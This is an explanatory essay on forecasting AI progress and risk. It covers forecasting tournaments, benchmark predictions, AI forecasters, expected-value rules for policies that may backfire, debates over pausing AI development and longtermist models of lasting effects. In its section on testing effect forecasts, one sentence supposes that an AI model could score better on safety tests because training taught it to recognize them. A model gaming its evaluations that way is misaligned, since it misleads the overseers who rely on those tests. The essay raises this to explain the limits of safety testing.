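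Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

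Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and all of them did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants, on average, did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was possibly enough to beat the no-change method, but not enough to beat the trend method.

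The institute had hoped to use these scores to judge whose forecasts for 2100 were more credible, but the most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the least accurate quarter. The results therefore don't support citing superforecasters' record as a reason to trust their low estimates, or citing the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks as proof that 3% is closer to the truth. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030.

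### AI forecasts since 2025

The institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public has been making forecasts since the summer of 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and panel member, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven and concerns the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

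Others had expected a much longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

In his forecasts for the panel, he expected faster progress than most, but AI improved even faster. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

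Todd picked these examples himself, so they don't measure the panel's overall accuracy. He also lists correct forecasts, such as most forecasters' expectation that there would be no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, far above the median forecast.

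An AI model nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. The forecast was for METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this stood at 1.5 hours when a new survey began on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

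Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved less than these results might suggest. The same survey defined AGI as an affordable AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, compared with 2047 for the superforecasters. But panelists do expect more from AI than they did. When they first joined, 38% of the experts thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040, compared with 53% of the same experts nine months later. Among superforecasters, that answer replaced a smaller effect, comparable to that of credit cards, as the most common choice.

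*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Their answer, 23%, is widely misreported as the chance they give to rapid progress by then. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of colleagues to choose "rapid".

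Some forecasters have moved their AGI dates by years, both earlier and later. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. By these estimates, their scenario was too fast but more accurate than the forecasts of most people who had called it far-fetched.

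Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

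Forecasters are right to move a date when the evidence changes, but people who study AI progress full-time had given less than a 4% chance to something that was three months away. METR's estimate is rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the surprise may be smaller than it looks. If the estimate holds up, dates from even the best-informed forecasters should come with wide margins on both sides.

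### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly has AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that, in early rounds, the professionals led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 29) in the second quarter of 2025.

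The gap narrowed over the next year. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the first round of 2026, in which 176 AI systems answered 297 scored questions and the professionals answered about a third of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. The professionals still led narrowly, but the two groups tied on questions from that summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its own test. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

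Even forecasts of AI's progress at forecasting have been too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) extrapolated the trend and put parity with human forecasters about six months away, though it noted that several people in the field thought AI was moving faster.

These contests cover only the near future, since every question in a Metaculus round is resolved within about four months. Researchers can test AI systems over longer periods by asking about events that have already happened, as several papers have done, but a model may have learned the answers in training or may find them in a search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of superhuman forecasting that depend on this method. An AI system that matches the best human forecasters over four months has earned some trust over that period, but it has no more of a track record than they do on forecasts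 for 2050.

### From milestones to catastrophes

Over a few years, extending the current trend is hard to beat as a forecasting method, but a planner who uses it still has to choose which trend to extend. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often forecast a pace about halfway between the old one and the new one. The new pace continued, so his forecasts were too slow.

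Forecasters have shown some skill at predicting slow changes 25 years ahead, especially where specialists knew the causes and had seen them at work. In 1997, nuclear specialists could study several countries that had built bombs and others, such as Sweden and South Africa, that had given up their programs, while people who forecast AI catastrophe have no past example to study.

Since 2022, forecasts have mostly predicted AI milestones later than they happened. If that continues, users can correct for it by expecting AI to pass a test sooner than the median forecaster does. This correction would make forecasts less accurate if progress stalled. Even then, an if-then commitment that triggers too early usually does less harm than one that triggers too late.

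Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities didn't necessarily underestimate its dangers, and none of the 38 scored questions in the 2022 tournament was about a catastrophe. But superforecasters in the tournament said they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction risk from AI, to about 1%, if AGI or something equally transformative arrived by 2070. By their own reasoning, faster progress should make them more worried.

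The evidence so far doesn't show whether the tournament's experts, who said 3%, or its superforecasters, who said 0.38%, were right. A government doesn't always need to know, because the $100 program that removes 1% of the risk is worth funding on either figure. If the program removes only 0.1% of the risk, it is worth funding at 3% but not at 0.38%, and the government has to choose which group to believe without a track record on such events.

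## Predicting whether an action helps or harms

Whichever group the government believes, it could choose the wrong remedy even if it is right about the danger. In the 1980s doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

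An action can also be worth taking when nobody knows much about the hazard. An AI developer may have no idea how likely someone is to try to steal its models, but if better security is cheap and can't make theft easier, the developer doesn't need a precise forecast before adding it.

### How sure one has to be of the direction

Suppose an action lowers the risk of catastrophe by *d* with probability *q*, and otherwise raises it by *b*. It also costs *k*, in the same units as the risk. The expected benefit is

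*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *b* − *k*

which is positive when

*q* > (*b* + *k*)/(*b* + *d*)

At $10 million a life, lowering someone's chance of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000. A program that costs $1,000 a person therefore has a *k* of 0.01 points. If the program would either lower or raise the risk by 0.1 points, *q* must exceed 0.11/0.2, or 55%. The table keeps the possible benefit at 0.1 points and varies the possible harm.

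| Possible harm, *b* (points) | Required *q* at $1,000 a person | Required *q* at $100 a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 84% |
| 1 | 92% | 91% |

A program that can't backfire is worth trying even if it will probably do nothing. Once the possible harm, *b*, is as large as the possible benefit, *d*, cutting the price tenfold hardly helps to justify the program, because *q* has to exceed *b*/(*b* + *d*) even if the program is free. Any estimate of *b* includes only harms that somebody has thought of.

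The hazard affects the required confidence only if it changes *d*, *b* or both. Suppose the $1,000 program either removes 1% of the risk or adds the same amount. At a hazard of 10%, either change is 0.1 percentage points, and the required confidence is 55%. Doubling the hazard to 20% lowers the required confidence only to 52.5%, because the program could then do twice as much harm as well as twice as much good. Someone who thinks the program is equally likely to help or harm shouldn't fund it at any hazard.

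That person would get nothing from a perfect forecast of the hazard, but could gain a lot from learning whether the program helps or harms. At a 10% hazard, there is a 50% chance of learning that the program helps, in which case it is worth 0.09 points after its cost. Learning this is therefore worth 0.045 points, or $4,500 a person, more than four times the program's cost.

It is hard to show that anyone meets even a 55% accuracy requirement. Someone who tossed a coin to guess whether each of 100 policies would help or harm would have about an 18% chance of getting at least 55 right. With 400 policies, the chance of getting at least 55% right falls to about 3%, but nobody has a record of 400 scored predictions about AI policy.

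### Three disputes about backfiring

People who worry about AI disagree about whether some of their own best-known efforts, such as early publicity, help or harm. The argument for publicity is that governments can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

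The case against publicizing AI risk is that people who hear how powerful AI could become may also conclude that it is worth building. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build AGI. Concern about risk also helped to create Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was working on AI's risks by 2016 and came to think that a careful company could make the whole industry safer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These cases show that people who worry about AI sometimes go on to build it, but they don't show that publicity did net harm, since Musk might have started an AI company without the book, and other developers might have been less careful than Anthropic.

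Another dispute is about safety research that makes products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes AI models better at doing what people ask. Companies will adopt such methods even if no law requires it, because customers want them. But the methods also attract money and may bring dangerous models sooner. Suppose a piece of research lowers the risk by 0.2 points, and every month of lost preparation raises it by 0.05 points. The research is then harmful if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than four months. In Gan's model, a developer loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

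Anthropic's strategy raises the same question. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He acknowledges that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Some evidence supports each view. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy, but competition also helped end its promise to pause.

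Pauses are the most disputed action. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. Anthropic has similarly said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (Downes, 2026, commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

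Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for six. If China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to three months, but if China's progress falls by half without new American work to copy, the lead is still six months. Both sides of the debate over pausing could therefore try to measure how much of China's progress depends on America's.

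A pause could also fail even if developers had no rivals. If they keep improving their methods while they aren't training, the next model may be a bigger jump than it otherwise would be. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this as one reason to restrict how companies use new models internally instead of blocking the next round of training. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explores the same worry with a deliberately simple model. In that model, a pause that mostly slows software could make the later burst of progress faster.

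The word "pause" covers actions with different effects, so a single probability that "pausing helps" is of little use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. It includes inspections because the parties don't trust each other. If the inspections worked, rivals couldn't use the halt to catch up, but reaching the agreement would be much harder than pausing one company.

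### What a six-week delay would do

In November 2026 Amodei announced a small pause of this kind. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

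The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI research speeds itself up. The model measures progress by "effective compute", which is how much computing power today's methods would need to train an equally capable AI. It grows when developers use more computing power or find better methods. How quickly they find better methods depends on the computing power available for experiments, the speed of coding, and researchers' skill at choosing what to try. As AI improves, it takes over more of the coding and then more of the choosing, which can speed up progress further. The group runs many simulations with different values for these quantities and looks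 at when AI reaches each milestone. A policy's estimated effect is the difference between the milestone dates with and without it.

The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI in most of the simulations. This probably explains the small estimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting with the models they already have, and any better methods they find will be ready for the run in January. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged a similar weakness in his own proposal to limit pretraining, which leaves out advances made at other stages (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

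Other measures have a larger effect in the model because they interfere with the research itself. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new AI model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the group's latest model to this proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

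| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
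| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The ranking is more credible than the exact figures. Only some of the model's inputs rest on data, and the group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo has said he trusts the model's forecast of when AI will automate coding more than its forecast of how fast AI will improve afterward, and the effect of a waiting period depends heavily on that speed. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results aren't an independent check. The group also campaigns to delay superintelligence to 2040, which gives it a reason to find small measures inadequate, although it welcomed Anthropic's announcement as a step in the right direction.

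All these estimates are about dates, but the government needs to know about risk. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off advancing its models and onto work such as alignment. If that work succeeds, it could matter far more than two or three days.

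Even a delay of two or three days could be valuable. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk by five percentage points, with each day contributing equally. Two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.03 points, which is worth about $3,000 to each American if a life is valued at $10 million. But a modest chance of backfiring can outweigh a benefit this small. If the delay might instead let a less careful rival take the lead and raise the risk by 0.3 points, Anthropic would have to be about 91% sure that this wouldn't happen to justify the delay, even if the delay cost nothing.

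### Conditional forecasts and causes

Most forecasters don't have a simulation to run with and without a policy, but they can still give two conditional forecasts of the risk, one if a government adopts the policy and one if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend this format, with questions such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Forecasters often give only one. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for example, covers only a world without a deliberate slowdown.

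Even with both forecasts, subtracting one from the other can give the wrong sign. In an invented example, a country is equally likely to have an alarming AI accident or a few calm years. An accident would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought. A strict safety law would remove a fifth of the risk in either case, but legislators are much more likely to pass it after an accident.

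| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming accident | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Calm years | 20% | 5% | 4% |

If the law passes, there was probably an accident, so a well-calibrated forecaster puts the risk at

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4% = 13.6%

If it doesn't pass, the years were probably calm, and the risk is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law appear to add 5.6 percentage points of risk. In fact, passing the law whatever happens would lower the average risk from 12.5% to 10%. Conversely, a useless law will seem to help if competent governments are more likely to pass safety laws and are also better at handling AI in general.

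One remedy is to ask what the risk would be if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. The toss is unrelated to accidents or competence, so any difference in risk comes from the law. Conditioning on other variables, as Alexander suggests, would also show the correct reduction in each row of the table, but only if the forecasters know which facts influence both the law and the risk.

Forecasts about timing can also lead people to make worse choices. *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* observes that people almost never express AI timelines in terms of what they could do about them. Its author has seen people drop a promising project because it might not reach its full value until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turned out to be worse. A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive in 2028 is a reason to count only the benefits a project would produce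 before then, but the slower project may still produce more benefits by that date.

### How to test an effect forecast

A forecast of an action's effect usually depends on several smaller claims, and people can test some of them. A developer could assign a new safeguard at random to half of its AI agents and count how often each half breaks the rules. If forecasters wrote down their predictions beforehand, the trial would also show which of them understood the safeguard. The trial couldn't show how a rival company or a foreign government would react.

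Some of those reactions should be visible soon. The case for Anthropic's delay depends on whether its security is better in January than it was in November, whether a competitor takes the lead in the meantime, and whether Chinese developers close the gap. Supporters and critics could assign probabilities to all three now and compare them with the results during 2027.

A near-term measure is good evidence only if there is a separate reason to think it changes with the risk. Doctors could see within days that the heart drugs suppressed irregular beats, but that was a poor guide to whether patients would live. Similarly, an AI model might do better on safety tests because training has taught it to recognize them.

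Simulations also need to be checked. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI models to get the same adversarial scrutiny as climate models, with outsiders challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with what happened. The AI Futures Project's grading of its *AI 2027* scenario tested only its capability forecasts, so it provides little evidence about whether the group is right about the effect of a delay.

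Past technology policy can provide complete cases. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on rules for resuming. American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s more closely match the fear of helping rivals, since foreign companies could sell products that American ones couldn't. Researchers could give forecasters the facts known when such a policy began and ask them to predict its effects. The cases would have to be obscure, because people already know how the famous ones ended. Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the policy, which is sometimes possible. For example, the extra traffic deaths from airport screening could be estimated because there were good records of driving before and after.

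There are too few good cases to show that someone is right about whether an action helps or harms 55% of the time instead of 50%. But even a short record can expose overconfidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer out of ten cases right only about once in 600 tries. When an action could do much more harm than good, its supporters need to be about 90% confident that it will help, so ten past cases would be a useful test of whether to believe them.

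## How long an action's effects last

A helpful action may be worth little if its effects soon disappear. For example, a law that limits AI training stops having any effect if the next government repeals it. How long effects last matters most to people who give weight to future generations, because in their view most of what is at stake is in the far future.

Longtermism is the view that, at least in the most important choices, what we ought to do depends mainly on our possible effects on the far future. The argument for it starts from the size of the future. Earth should stay habitable for about another 500 million years. If six billion healthy people lived on it throughout, they would live roughly ten million times as many years in total as everyone now alive has left. If people settled other star systems, the total could be far larger. Even a slight improvement to those distant years could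 then outweigh anything we do for the present.

The objection is that our influence may fade faster than the importance of the future grows. *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (Tarsney, 2019) gives one reason to expect this. The things most worth changing are usually things that other people can change too. Someone who carves their initials into a rock in an empty field can expect them to last a thousand years because nobody else cares about them, but nobody can expect an AI treaty to last that long, because other people may want to change it.

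### Canceling events

Tarsney models the objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. If a project prevents human extinction, an asteroid could still kill everyone later. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved and built a civilization in their place. After either event, the world is the same whether or not the project succeeded. Tarsney calls these canceling events "exogenous nullifying events".

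If they come at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is exp(−*rt*). Adding up that chance over all future years gives the expected duration of the effect:

∫ exp(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*

If effects end at a constant rate of 1% a year, they last 100 years on average, and each has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 0.1% a year, they last 1,000 years on average.

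The rates of different canceling events add up. Suppose a safety law faces repeal at a rate of 10% a year, and without it another government would have passed the same law at a rate of 10% a year. Then *r* is 20%, and the law makes a difference for only five years on average. Making the law impossible to repeal would raise that average only to ten years. Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to both kinds of event, since an extinct species doesn't come back. Tarsney therefore suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values.

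A short program can have a lasting effect. Muñoz Morán suggests in *Technical Report* that few actions lower risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would often have done something similar. But if five years of inspections stop an AI from killing everyone in the third year, humanity can survive for thousands of years after the inspections end.

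### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The benchmark is public health work in poor countries, where vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. If each life saved is worth 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in good health), the money buys 10,000 QALYs. The rival project is research that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered pandemics. Tarsney counts only its benefits more than 1,000 years from now, so *t* = 0 is about the year 3000. The value of the project is

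*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) × exp(−*rt*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *T*

Here *p* is how much the project raises the chance that civilization exists in 1,000 years, *v*(*t*) is the value per year of civilization existing at time *t*, and *T* is when the universe, or the solar system, can no longer support it. Because *p* is a net effect, it depends on a forecast of whether the project helps or harms.

To estimate *p*, Tarsney imagines that all of humanity works only on survival for 1,000 years, and supposes that this would raise the chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of that labor. Multiplying that share by one percentage point gives a *p* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he considers far too pessimistic. At that rate, lowering the risk by one basis point would cost $5 quadrillion, compared with about $40 billion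 for Shulman and Thornley's package.

In the steady-state version of the model, people stay in the solar system and *v*(*t*) never changes. In the growth version, they spread out in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of stars they have reached grows roughly with the cube of time:

*v*(*t*) = value on Earth + value per star × number of stars within reach

| Assumption | Steady state | Growth |
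|---|---|---|
| Added chance of survival, *p* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Value on Earth per year | 6 billion QALYs | 6 billion QALYs |
| Value per settled star per year | None | 300 million QALYs |
| Start of settlement | Never | 1,000 years from now |
| Speed of settlement | None | A tenth of the speed of light |
| Stars per million cubic light-years | Not needed | 22 in and around the Milky Way, 0.00029 beyond |
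| End of the period, *T* | 500 million years | 100 trillion years |

In the steady-state version, civilization on Earth produces 600,000 times the benchmark's 10,000 QALYs every year. Multiplying this by *p* gives the project 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ of the benchmark's value for each year that the difference lasts. The difference therefore has to last about 83 million years on average for the project to match the benchmark, so the project does worse than the benchmark when *r* is above 0.0000012% a year. In the growth version, it does worse when *r* is above 0.0135% a year, which corresponds to an average duration of about 7,400 years.

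| Canceling events | Average duration | Project's value, steady state (benchmark = 1) | Project's value, growth (benchmark = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
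| 1 in 100 million years | 100 million years | 1.19 | 450 billion |

Near the growth threshold, cutting *r* to a tenth makes the project about 10,000 times as valuable, because the difference lasts ten times as long and settlers who travel ten times as long reach 1,000 times as many stars. For the same reason, an error in *p* matters much less here than an error in *r*. If the project were a hundred times less effective than Tarsney assumes, the threshold would fall only to about a third of its value. In the steady-state version, it would fall to a hundredth or less, and the project could never be the better option because Earth doesn't stay habitable long enough.

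Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below 1% a year but can't narrow it down much further. He thinks 0.0135% is toward the high end of plausible long-run rates, which favors the project if people settle space. The steady-state threshold is much harder to meet. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed that threshold even if we ignore wars and pandemics.

### What uncertainty does to the result

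Not knowing *r* generally helps the long-term project, because the average depends mostly on the cases where effects last longest. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years.

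Tarsney applies the same reasoning to his model. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that canceling events come no more than once in a million years. The project is then worth at least 47 times the benchmark, even though it probably achieves nothing. He concludes that the objection doesn't defeat longtermism for people who maximize expected value and don't mind relying on very small probabilities. For everyone else, the case for longtermism may depend on claims about the far future that are plausible but by no means obvious. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

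In 2022, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry criticized a draft of the paper as part of a program that recruited teams to find faults in influential work. They object that the model's canceling events begin only after 1,000 years, so a skeptic must first accept that an action's effects last that long. Strictly, *p* should already allow for anything that cancels the difference during that time. But *p* comes from a guess, so the model doesn't resolve the skeptic's main doubt about whether the effects would last.

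Extinction risk over the first millennium can greatly reduce the project's lasting effect. Suppose 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is only the project's effect on extinction risk this decade, and humanity then faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries. Only about 11% of the effect would remain after those ten centuries, which lowers the growth threshold from 0.0135% to about 0.008% a year. In the steady-state version, the project could no longer match the benchmark at any value of *r*.

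Effects can also wear off gradually, without a single event ending them. Friedman and colleagues imagine someone teaching a generation of leaders to calm nuclear crises, a skill their successors never learn. If 5% of the trained leaders leave office each year, the training lasts 20 years on average, however stable civilization is. Its benefits last longer only if it prevents a war that would have done permanent damage.

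A long future might also be bad. When Tarsney allows for enormous numbers of happy simulated minds around other stars, he assumes that the less extreme possibilities aren't bad on average. Friedman and colleagues reply that settlers could take factory farming with them or create simulated minds that suffer. They doubt that these possibilities reverse Tarsney's result, and Tarsney thinks it would be a strange coincidence if good and bad futures canceled out almost exactly. But if the bad futures outweighed the good ones, a lower *r* would make preventing extinction worse.

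### When one catastrophe follows another

Averting a catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to come soon afterward. Ord and Adamczewski built a simple model of this, which David Thorstad extends in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *h*. If humanity gets through this century, its expected future, counting this century, is worth *v*/*h*. A program that removes a fraction *e* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *e* × *h*, so it is worth

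(*e* × *h*) × (*v*/*h*) = *e* × *v*

The value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so each is worth half a century.

In the cost-loss rule, a higher hazard strengthens the case for protection because the loss stays the same. Here the loss is the future itself, whose expected length shrinks as the hazard rises, so learning whether the risk is 2% or 20% wouldn't change the value of a program that removes a fixed share of it. If the program removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher hazard weakens the case. Removing one point is worth 50 years when the risk is 2% but only 5 years when it is 20%.

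Thorstad then assumes that later centuries are more valuable than this one. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows in proportion to time | With its square | With its cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

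Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little value when the risk is high. If every century has the same value, lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in all future centuries is worth about 0.56 times the value of the present century.

These figures are small only compared with the astronomical ones that some longtermists expect. A tenth of a century is ten years of life for everyone on Earth, and a program that could provide that at a reasonable price would be well worth funding. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is so valuable that it outweighs everything else, especially when the people who make this claim also say that the risk is very high.

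### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when their technology is powerful but they haven't yet learned to control it. Those that survive it may be safe for a long time. Thorstad agrees that such a fall in risk would restore the case for prevention, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. The next table again gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends and that each century has the same value.

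| Length of the danger | 1% per century afterward | 0.1% afterward | 0.01% afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the risk lasts for a limited time, the value of reducing it depends on how large it is. If it lasts one century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth twice as much as removing a tenth of a 10% risk. If it lasts five centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth most when the risk is about 20% per century. Above that level, the reduction this century is larger, but humanity's lower chance of surviving the later centuries outweighs the gain.

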